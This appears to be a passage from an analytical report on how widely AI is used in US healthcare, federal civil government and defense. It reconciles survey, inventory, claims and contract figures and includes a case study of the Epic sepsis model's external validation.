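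In the Atlanta Fed's survey, the rates for any AI and for large language models differed by 24 points, which gives an idea of how much the definition could contribute. That was for all industries, and the difference could be larger in finance because predictive models are so common there. But BTOS doesn't exclude those models, so the definition could account for the full 24 points only if most American respondents had chatbots in mind when they answered. On these figures, a generous estimate is that definitions explain 24 points, a little under half of the gap.

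Definitions explain less about the highest rates. The Luxembourg survey has a narrower definition than the UK regulators' survey but a rate 11 points higher, so the difference must come from which firms answered or how they understood "use".

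## How widely is AI used in healthcare?

About 25% of American health care businesses use AI, but other surveys put the rate at 72% for doctors and 81% for hospitals. The low figure comes from the Census Bureau's BTOS, in which a two-dentist practice counts as much as a hospital chain. The higher figures come from surveys that list specific kinds or uses of AI and go to people likely to know about them.

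### Doctors' offices, nursing homes and child care

In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey for September 21 to October 4, 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 24.6% of all US businesses. After the bureau changed "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in the question, the sector's rate was 24.6% and then 25.3%.

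The 27.6% reading looks unusually high, so health care businesses probably didn't give up AI in October. In Kent Applied's table, the panel of firms that produced that reading had risen 5.6 points from 22.0% twelve weeks earlier, while the three panels before it rose by between 0.1 and 2.4 points. The two panels that saw the new wording rose by 1.1 and 1.3 points, so use was still growing, perhaps a little more slowly. Averaging the last six surveys with the old wording gives a steadier figure of 25.0%, which is 1.8 points above the average for all businesses.

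The rate of AI use in health care was 20.2% in a survey that ended on May 3, 2026, well below the 33.9% for finance and insurance in the same survey.

The older BTOS question, which covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services, gave much lower rates. Open Minds' *Ctrl + Staff* reports rates for health care of 5.9% in September 2023 and 8.3% in May 2025. The rate was already between 18% and 21% in November 2025, when the broader question began, so much of the apparent tripling since May 2025 comes from the change in wording.

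Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient providers. One explanation, in Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Lag Other Health Care Settings in AI Adoption* (2025), is that nursing homes were never part of the federal "meaningful use" program, which pushed hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records. Nursing homes may therefore have less software for vendors to add AI to.

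### Doctors, nurses and other health workers

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. It asked which of 17 listed uses of AI were currently part of their practice. According to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% chose at least one. Another 9% weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, and 19% chose none.

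The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, puts the share of physicians who use AI higher, at 81%, compared with 38% in 2023. But the 81% includes the 9% who weren't sure, an option the 2023 survey didn't offer, so 72% is the fairer figure to compare with 38%. Even that comparison isn't exact, because the AMA has since lengthened the list of uses.

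The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, which 39% of physicians used AI to do, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The question doesn't specify how often physicians use AI, so a doctor who occasionally reads an AI summary counts the same as one who uses AI to draft every note.

These figures may already be low. A newer survey, reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026), found that far more physicians now use AI than a year ago, often to keep up with published research or to help them decide on treatment. Nurses' daily use has doubled to 32%, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative work (Twenter, 2026, *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*).

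Across all health care occupations, the rate is lower. In a Census Bureau household survey from March 2026, about one in three health care workers had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41% of workers in other occupations. The gap grew to 12.2 points after an adjustment for age, education, income and employment characteristics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). (Both rates are well below the 55% that the bureau's list of 11 tasks gave for all workers, so the two measures must count use differently.)

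Health care businesses are slightly more likely than average to use AI, while health care workers are less likely to. Both can be true because a clinic needs only one AI user to count as an adopter, and the household survey includes support staff who spend their day with patients. Health care workers were less likely than others to use AI for generating ideas (19.6% against 36%) or administrative tasks (17.4% against 29.9%). The response rate was only 10.4%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

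### What hospitals report

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health record (EHR) in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The figures come from a regular survey of hospital technology by the federal government's health IT office and the American Hospital Association. The survey goes to each hospital's chief executive, who is asked to have the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT complete it. About half of hospitals respond.

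As in finance, this definition includes some older statistical methods. The survey asked about "machine learning or other predictive models" and gave APACHE IV, a formula that estimates how likely an intensive-care patient is to die, as an example of the other predictive models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) separated the two kinds in the 2024 answers and found that 52% of hospitals used machine learning in the EHR, while another 16% used only other predictive models there. Counting only machine learning would therefore reduce the 71% to about half of hospitals.

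The latest round of the survey ran from April to October 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI. This round was the first to cover AI that runs outside the EHR, which makes comparisons with 2024 difficult.

| Share of US hospitals using | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in the EHR | 31.5% | 61% |
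| Generative AI anywhere | – | 77% |
| Predictive AI in the EHR | 71% | 57% |
| Predictive AI anywhere | – | 69% |

The rate for generative AI in the EHR a little less than doubled from 2024 to 2025, reaching 61%. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure covered only the EHR.

The drop in predictive AI from 71% to 57% is probably not real either. The 2024 question included apps that the EHR launches, and in 2025 some hospitals may have put those models in the new category for AI outside the EHR. The 71% figure also excludes hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 57% figure includes them as non-users. Generative AI may well have overtaken predictive AI in 2025, but the change in questions could account for some of its lead.

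In 2025, 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. This was the most common use of AI, followed by predicting inpatients' risks at 70%. AI also helped interpret medical images at 55% of hospitals. Hospitals that used AI had adopted, on average, more than nine of the 16 listed uses.

By comparison, few doctors seem to use AI for notes. In the AMA survey a few months later, 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visits. The difference is partly because only 24% of those physicians named a hospital as their practice setting. A hospital can also answer yes when just one department is trying the software, so the 73% could include many hospitals where most doctors still type their own notes.

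### A quarter of businesses and four fifths of hospitals

Hospitals have almost no effect on the BTOS rate because there are so few of them. The American Hospital Association sent its 2025 survey to 6,175 hospitals, while doctors' and dentists' offices number in the hundreds of thousands. Suppose hospitals make up 1% of the sector's businesses and 81% of them use AI. The sector's overall rate is 25.0% if the rate among all the other businesses is 24.4%:

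$$0.01\times 81\% + 0.99\times 24.4\% \approx 25.0\%$$

If every hospital stopped using AI, the BTOS rate for healthcare would fall by less than one point. It would fall just as little if one in a hundred of the sector's other businesses stopped instead, so the figure is almost useless to a supervisor worried about emergency care.

The hospital survey counts each hospital separately, but 71% of hospitals belong to larger systems, which often choose software centrally. One AI purchase by a system with 40 hospitals can therefore add 40 users to the survey. Chang and colleagues found that among hospitals whose predictive AI came only from sources other than their EHR vendor, the share using it for billing rose by 60 percentage points in one year. They attribute such jumps partly to decisions by whole systems.

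In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a hospital system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. The rate was 96% for hospitals with more than 400 beds and 59% for those with fewer than 100. Large hospitals treat more patients, so the share of patients in a hospital with predictive AI was almost certainly higher than the 71% of hospitals that used it.

Size and system membership probably don't explain the whole gap in AI use between hospitals and other businesses. In Willison's BTOS averages, about 41% of American firms with 250 or more employees used AI, half the rate in the hospitals' own survey. Hospitals may really use more AI than other large employers, but the surveys also differ. The hospital survey mentions risk scores, which respondents might otherwise forget, and goes to someone who knows the software, while the BTOS form can go to anyone.

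### Authorized devices and devices in use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorized for sale in the US. By mid-2025 the list had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for reading scans. Each device counts once, whether no hospital has bought it or a thousand have, so the total doesn't measure how far AI has spread in medicine, though commentators often cite it as a sign of that.

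Insurance claims suggest much lower use. The American Medical Association, which maintains the procedure codes American doctors use to bill insurers, has created at least 16 codes for AI since 2018. Trilliant Health's *AI in Healthcare* counts 201,700 patients across all of these codes from 2018 to 2023, about 34,000 a year, mostly with heart conditions. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion claims and found that only two uses of AI, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims each.

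Claims miss a lot of AI use, however, because most authorized devices have no billing code of their own. If a hospital pays a yearly fee for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the claim may show only an ordinary brain scan. This would help explain why 55% of hospitals reported using AI for medical images in 2025 when so few patients had appeared in the claims up to 2023. Growth since 2023 must also explain some of the difference.

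The number of patients reached by AI devices each year could be anywhere from 34,000 to everyone scanned at more than half of the country's hospitals, a range too wide to be much use. A count of scans read with AI would narrow it, but would leave out the software that writes notes and many of the risk scores built into the EHR, which hospitals use without FDA authorization as devices.

### How many hospitals check their models

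A model that works at one hospital can fail at another with different patients, equipment or record-keeping. The 2024 hospital survey therefore included a question for users of predictive AI about what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

| Type of check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
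| Bias between groups of patients | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Chang and colleagues report that 82% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, but these figures include hospitals that checked only a few models. Hardly any of the remaining hospitals said they had checked none. Most didn't know, even though the respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. Since 71% of hospitals used predictive AI and 29% of those users couldn't report checking most of their models for accuracy, about one hospital in five was relying on models that were largely unchecked, as far as the respondent knew.

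Independent hospitals were the least likely to have checked their models. Only 41% of those using predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in systems. The 76% may overstate how well hospitals in systems check their models, because a check on the whole system's data counts for every member. A small rural hospital could count as having evaluated a model that its parent had tested mainly on patients in a big city. The survey question also didn't cover what the checks found or whether the hospital changed anything as a result.

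Everson and colleagues looked at hospitals that either had generative AI in 2024 or planned to have it within a year. Those that did all three kinds of check on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to already have generative AI than those that did one kind. The questions about checks covered only predictive models, so the answers don't show how many hospitals test the note-writing software that has spread since.

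### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, whose electronic health record system is in 53% of American hospitals, offered its customers a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The original version was a statistical formula that Epic fitted to 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It updated each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic kept the model's details private, and outsiders had published very little evidence on whether it worked.

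*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues took 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and identified the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis, using surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention along with diagnosis codes and clinical signs. They then looked at the model's scores from before the sepsis began.

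The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{sepsis}} > \text{score}_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

Epic had told customers to expect its model to score between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found a score of 0.63. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

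They also worked out what would happen if the hospital sent an alert whenever a score reached 6, a setting within Epic's recommended range. The model would have flagged 6,971 stays, 843 of them with sepsis:

$$\text{share of sepsis cases caught}=\frac{843}{2552}\approx 33\% \qquad \text{share of alerts that were right}=\frac{843}{6971}\approx 12\%$$

The model would have missed two thirds of the cases while sending alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Doctors had already spotted many of the 843 cases it did catch. Only 183 of those were patients who hadn't received antibiotics in good time, the group an alert could have helped most.

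Epic objected that the test hadn't allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair, since the model might perform better after tuning, but many hospitals may not have done any. Results from one hospital also can't show how the model performed elsewhere. Part of the gap between the two AUC figures may come from different definitions of sepsis, since Epic's relied partly on when doctors started treatment.

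In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. That September, the FDA issued guidance that treated software that warns of sepsis as a medical device.

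Before the Michigan study, an adoption survey would have counted Epic's sepsis model as a success. Hundreds of hospitals had chosen it, so they all shared its weaknesses at the same time, and their choices gave other hospitals little evidence that it worked. The current hospital survey still doesn't separate good models from bad ones. In 2025, 70% of hospitals reported using models to predict inpatients' risks. The survey's first example of that use is early detection of sepsis, so a hospital running Epic's original formula could have reported it.

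### From 25% to 81%

| Estimate | Who is counted | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, average of six surveys to October 4, 2026 | Health care and social assistance businesses | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% |
| Nurse survey, reported October 2026 | Nurses | Daily use | 32% |
| Census household survey, March 2026 | Health care workers | Use at work in the last week | About 33% |
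| AMA, January to February 2026 | Physicians | At least one of 17 uses | 72% |
| Eliciting Insights, 2026 | 120 health systems | At least one AI application | 75% |
| Hospital survey, April to October 2025 | Hospitals | Any predictive or generative AI | 81% |

The hospital figure is the oldest in the table, so the true gap is wider than the table shows. Around the time that survey closed, the BTOS rate for the sector was about 20%, about 60 points below the hospitals' 81%.

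Differences in what counts as AI explain a smaller part of that gap. Counting only AI inside the EHR lowers the hospitals' figure from 81% to 66%. Also excluding tools that don't use machine learning or generative AI would lower it further, but it would still be far above the rate for the sector's businesses. Most of the gap must therefore come from comparing hospitals with small practices and from differences in who fills in the form.

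Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* puts AI use among health systems at 75% in 2026 and 59% in 2025, based on surveys by the market research firm Eliciting Insights. The 2025 rate is 22 points below that year's rate for hospitals, even though hospitals in systems are more likely to use AI than independent ones. Larger systems may be more likely to use AI, in which case the systems that use it would own a disproportionate share of hospitals. Executives may also count only recently bought products as "AI applications" and forget the risk scores that came with their records software. Some of the difference could be chance, since the sample had only 120 systems.

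## How widely is AI used in civil government?

Civil government has no adoption rate comparable to the 25% for American health care businesses, because the Census Bureau's business survey excludes government. The United States has a public list of the ways federal agencies use AI, with 3,611 entries for 2025. A few other sources give rates, which range from 21% to 87%. They differ mainly because some measure use by employees and others by whole agencies, and because they set different thresholds for how often someone must use AI to be included.

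### How a use gets onto the federal list

An executive order of December 2020 first required agencies to keep these lists, known as use-case inventories, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, sets the rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. AI inside other software and AI that a contractor developed for the agency both count.

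Agencies have to list an AI use from when they start developing or buying it until the year after they retire it. An entry can therefore refer to AI that is not yet in use or is no longer in use.

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the federal inventory of AI uses. Civilian agencies can leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research, and they can keep entries off the public version if the law protects the information. For 2025, OMB also let them report 20 common uses separately from their individual entries, including drafting documents, writing code, transcribing meetings and unlocking a phone with one's face. An agency can report each of these once, however many of its offices do it.

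### From 1,200 entries to 3,611

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the lists for fiscal 2022. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 of 23 major civilian agencies, of which only about 200 were in use. For later years, the table uses Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), with the exact 2025 total from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The 2023 and 2024 totals are calculated from the growth rates and shares that Brookings gives.

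| Inventory | Entries | Agencies with entries | Entries flagged as higher-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 1,200 | 20 | – |
| 2023 | about 720 | 21 | – |
| 2024 | about 2,130 | – | 351 (16.5%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 445 (12.3%) |

Agencies probably changed what they listed in 2023 rather than giving up 40% of their AI. NASA has since changed what it lists too. Its list grew from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop that there had been no major change in how the agency used AI. NASA had started listing research and development uses that it hadn't reported before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The government's total grew by 69% that year, or about 51% without NASA.

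Government Executive puts the growth at 105%, because it starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, which looks like a tally from before some agencies had filed. Government Executive also counts 56 agencies that submitted something, 15 more than Brookings. The other 15 may have sent only the list of common uses, or a notice that they don't use AI.

The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest list, just ahead of NASA. Veterans Affairs has about 370 entries, Energy 340 and Justice about 315. These five account for over half the total. The 11 small agencies that took part have 60 entries altogether.

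Nearly 60% of the entries that give a stage are at the pilot stage or earlier, and about 9% of all entries are retired. That leaves about 30% in regular operation, or roughly 1,100 uses if the entries without a stage are like the rest. By that estimate, the number in operation has grown more than fivefold since 2022, while the total has tripled. Changes in reporting affect both figures, but the number in operation is more useful because it leaves out plans.

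### Which uses are high-impact

Agencies must mark a use as high-impact if AI is "the principal basis" for a decision or action with serious effects, such as whether someone gets a benefit. They must test high-impact uses before launch, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. In 2024, under the Biden administration, the equivalent labels also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome.

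The share of entries flagged as high-risk fell from 16.5% to 12.3% after the test changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Among those flagged in 2024, agencies kept the high-risk label on 175 and dropped it from 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies justified the change by saying that AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

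Another 110 entries fall into categories that the rules presume to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they weren't. Adding these would raise the 2025 share to 15.4%, close to the 2024 figure, so much of the apparent fall may come from how agencies apply the new test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that when AI informs a human decision, it "can be really hard to tell" whether the AI is the principal basis for that decision. Friedler thinks it would be easier to tell whether AI is part of the process at all.

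The next list may show fewer hiring tools as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

For a supervisor interested in reliance, the most useful part of the inventory is the extra information agencies must report about high-impact uses in operation, such as whether there is a fail-safe that limits harm. But more than 85% of these entries lack some of the required risk information. The inventory also has a field for the supplier's name, which could help measure provider concentration, but most entries for 2025 give no details about who developed the system. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses that do give these details.

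### What auditors found in the lists

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also covers generative AI at 11 agencies. Their generative AI entries rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all their AI entries rose from 571 to 1,110, so the generative share grew from 6% to 25%. However, 159 of the 282 were still being planned, bought or developed, so most weren't yet in use. Later lists could show fewer generative entries even as use grows, because agencies can now report drafting, summarizing and coding collectively.

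The inventories have never been complete. GAO found missing or inaccurate data in the 2022 inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, published in March 2026, had seven entries, none close to full implementation. Brookings says the inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up in 2025.

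The most detailed check is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had 49 entries on its public list of AI uses and 107 on its internal one in December 2024. Much of that difference is legitimate, since agencies can withhold sensitive uses and some research. But 62 of the 126 entries on the internal list in June 2025 had at least one quality problem, such as a missing stage or no stated benefit.

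Some AI wasn't on the internal list either. IRS officials told GAO they hadn't known that the contractor ID.me used AI, including biometric technology, to verify taxpayers' identities. Criminal investigators had left out several tools that gather information online. As of May 2025, the IRS had no plans to search its existing contracts for other AI, though GAO thought the IRS's new contract software could do so.

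The IRS list appears to have grown more than twelvefold in under three years, from ten entries in August 2022, partly because 43 uses already under way before that first list joined the internal one only in 2023 or later. The rules on older statistical methods also changed. Agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. A formula like the one lenders use to estimate defaults could therefore enter the list one year and leave it the next without changing.

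GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS built a model to select tax returns for audit in a research program, and two other units now use it to find people who haven't paid enough tax. The IRS lists this as one use, but GAO thinks it should be several, because the risks differ between groups of taxpayers. But the IRS had at least six separate entries for similar tools that extract data from paper tax forms. If all six tools had come from one supplier under one contract, it might well have listed them once.

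### A chatbot for 100,000 people and a pilot for five

Suppose one department gives a chatbot to 100,000 employees, and another has five people test a program that sorts letters. Each adds one entry to the inventory. If the second department runs 20 such pilots, it will have 20 times as many entries as the first, though at most 100 people use its AI. Under the 2025 rules, the chatbot might not get its own entry, because the first department could report it among the common uses.

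An adoption rate needs the number of people who use AI and the number who could. Let a department have $N$ employees and $K$ AI uses, and let $u_k$ be the number of employees involved in use $k$. Some employees may use several systems, so

$$\frac{\max_k u_k}{N}\;\le\;\text{adoption rate}\;\le\;\min\left(1,\;\frac{\sum_k u_k}{N}\right)$$

In a department of 100,000 people, 20 pilots with five users each would mean an adoption rate between 0.005% and 0.1%, depending on how many people use more than one pilot. If everyone used all 20 systems, the rate would be 100%. The inventory would list 20 systems ($K=20$) in both cases, and OMB doesn't collect the number of users of each system ($u_k$).

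Employees may also be the wrong denominator for measuring AI use in a public service. The IRS listed 13 voice bots and chatbots for taxpayers in June 2025. Taxpayers used them in more than 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in the 2025 season. Use can grow nearly fivefold without adding an entry to the list. To judge how much taxpayers depend on the bots, a supervisor would want to know what share of all inquiries the bots handle and how many the remaining staff could take if the bots failed.

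### Counting public bodies

In 2022, 20 of the 23 US agencies that GAO reviewed, or 87%, had at least one current or planned use of AI. This rate counts every agency equally, as a firm-weighted rate does for companies. It was already too close to 100% to show much of the growth since then.

The UK's National Audit Office also surveyed a fixed set of public bodies. Of the 87 that responded in autumn 2023, 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning it. The American figure of 87% includes planned uses, so it is more comparable to the British 70% than to the 37%. The British figures are now three years old, and some of those pilots have presumably become regular services.

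Britain also has a public register of algorithmic tools, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It held 33 records in January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The audit office's 37% means that about 32 bodies already had at least one AI system in use in 2023. Even if each had only one, 33 records would barely cover them. The register and the audit office's figure don't cover exactly the same organizations or tools, but the register probably badly understated how far AI had spread.

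### Asking public employees

Surveys of workers avoid having to define what counts as one use of AI. In the last quarter of 2025, 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year, according to *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by the Gallup researcher Makridis. The share was 17% in the second quarter of 2023 and 28% in the second quarter of 2024.

| Gallup, last quarter of 2025 | Public sector | Private sector |
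|---|---|---|
| Daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Less often, but at least a few times a year | 22% | 16% |
| Any use | 43% | 41% |

Government's small lead over the private sector in the share of employees who use AI at all is partly due to its larger share of white-collar jobs, so it might trail if Gallup compared people doing similar work. In finance, 40% of employees used AI frequently, almost twice the public-sector rate. The public sector includes state and local employees such as teachers and police officers, who far outnumber federal office workers, so the 43% figure is not a reliable estimate of AI use at the agencies in the federal inventory.

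In public organizations that had adopted AI, 78% of employees with little support from managers used it, as did 88% of those with strong support. Because 43% of all public employees used AI, at most about 55% can have worked in such organizations (0.43 divided by 0.78), far below the 87% of agencies with at least one AI use. The two figures cover different levels of government, and employees may also not know about AI used elsewhere in their organization.

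The public-sector rate is probably higher by now. Half of all American employees used AI at work in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, which also draws on Gallup. At OPM, more than 70% of staff actively used at least one large language model by September 2026, the agency's chief information officer told a conference (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). OPM is a small agency that does mostly desk work and offers its staff four chatbots, so its rate is likely well above the government's average.

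Figures on how many employees have access to AI are less precise. An OMB official said this spring that more than three quarters of the 24 largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the agencies' sizes, because only 13 agencies in the civilian inventory have more than 15,000 employees, and some of the 24, including OPM, have far fewer than 10,000. The official may have been adding agencies together or counting contractors.

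Until the end of September 2026, agencies paid OpenAI $1 a year for ChatGPT. The new agreement charges by consumption, so their bills should soon be a better guide to actual use.

The simplest way to measure AI adoption across the federal government would be to ask employees at every agency the same question. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used to run a government-wide employee survey that could have included such a question. Under OPM's *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements 2026 and Beyond*, agencies now run their own surveys and choose the timing and method, as long as they include a short list of required questions. Unless AI use is on that list, each agency can decide whether to ask about it and how to word the question.

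## How much is known about AI use in defense?

No published statistic shows what share of military units, defense workers or arms makers use AI. The Pentagon keeps some of its AI secret and is exempt from the federal use-case inventory. The Census Bureau's business survey leaves out the armed forces and doesn't separate arms makers from other manufacturers. The best substitute is the Pentagon's count of people who have used its chatbot platform, 1.7 million out of 3 million by September 2026. That count mostly reflects office work, so it is a poor guide to how much the military uses AI to choose targets or control weapons.

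### Projects

The Pentagon makes internal lists of its AI projects. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the first list had 685 projects as of April 2021, at least 232 of them in the Army. The list left out classified projects and those paid for from the operation and maintenance budget, which covers the running of equipment and software already in service. It therefore leaned toward AI still in development.

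It is also more than five years old and predates ChatGPT. A new list would have the same weakness as the civilian inventories, which count every project equally, however many people use it. In 2023 the same auditors found that the Pentagon hadn't defined which staff made up its AI workforce, so personnel records can't fill the gap either.

### Budgets

The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Most of the difference comes from what the two totals include. About $9.4 billion of the 2026 total was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, and a person may steer a remotely operated aircraft for its whole flight. Without the aircraft, the 2026 total falls to about $4 billion.

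Any total for military AI spending depends on what the analyst counts as AI. Suppose a $100 million fighter jet has $2 million of software that recognizes objects on radar. An analyst could count just the software, the whole radar or the entire jet.

Spending on data centers could also raise the AI budget sharply before anyone in the military uses AI more. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program to build government-owned data centers for secure computing. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior official calling computing power one of the department's biggest challenges.

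Searching budget documents for "artificial intelligence" will become a less reliable way to track AI spending. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America, so a search for the old term could show a fall in spending that never happened.

### Contracts

News reports usually give a contract's ceiling, the most the government may spend under it. The amount obligated, which the government has legally committed to pay, can be far lower. The contract the Pentagon signed with OpenAI in June 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, but the official notice showed only about $2 million obligated at the start. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) likewise gives a ceiling for Anthropic's contract, "up to $200 million".

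The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and other data for commanders, may have the largest contract ceiling of any single AI system in regular military use. In 2025 the Pentagon raised that ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that officials justified the increase by citing "growing demand", so the ceiling is partly a forecast of use. A March 2026 memo ordered the military to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. Such programs normally have their own line in the budget, so better spending figures may follow.

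### How many people use GenAI.mil?

GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models for office work and other tasks. It started with Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT arrived on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Official counts of GenAI.mil's users are hard to reconcile. In June, Constantin (2026) gave a figure of 1.5 million "daily users" in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. In early July, Kelley (2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the platform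 and that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure, for a single week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

| Reported | Number | Described as | Share of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 15, 2026 | 1.5 million | Daily users | 50% |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Users | 57% |
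| September 22 | 1.7 million | Have used it | 57% |
| September 22 | About 500,000 | Use generative AI nearly every day | 17% |
| September 24 | More than 2 million | Users in one week | 67% |

The June figure is probably a count of everyone who had ever used the platform. If it had 1.5 million daily users then, that number must have fallen by two thirds by September, while officials were describing an explosion in use. Constantin and Mazol also differ on what the starting figure of 80,000 counts. Constantin gives it as the number of GenAI.mil users at the December launch, but Mazol gave it as the number of people in the department using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, almost a year earlier.

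The September figures conflict too, because the reported number of weekly users is higher than the reported number of people who had ever used the platform. Mazol may have repeated a total from July, before ChatGPT and Grok brought in new people. Or the weekly figure may count people twice if they used two of the models. Neither explanation is certain, so 2 million is better treated as an upper estimate of how many people have tried the platform than as a measure of weekly use.

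The denominator may also be wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, describes the 3 million as military and civilian workers, but contractors can also use GenAI.mil. If 200,000 of the 1.7 million users were contractors, 50% of the department's own personnel would have used it, instead of 57%.

The cumulative total counts everyone who has ever tried the platform, even once, so it can never fall. The figure of half a million frequent users is more informative, though it was only Mazol's rough impression. That is 17% of personnel, which falls between the 12% in the RPS and the 23% in the NORC poll for daily use at work in November 2025.

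Some of this use is compulsory. One official told reporters they refuse to look at any work their team hasn't run through AI at least once (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said they can finish in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. That official also complained that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox. Others evidently could build agents, since the Pentagon reported in April that its workforce had made 100,000 of them. Even if a different person made each one, only about 6% of the 1.7 million users would have built an agent.

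### Intelligence and targeting

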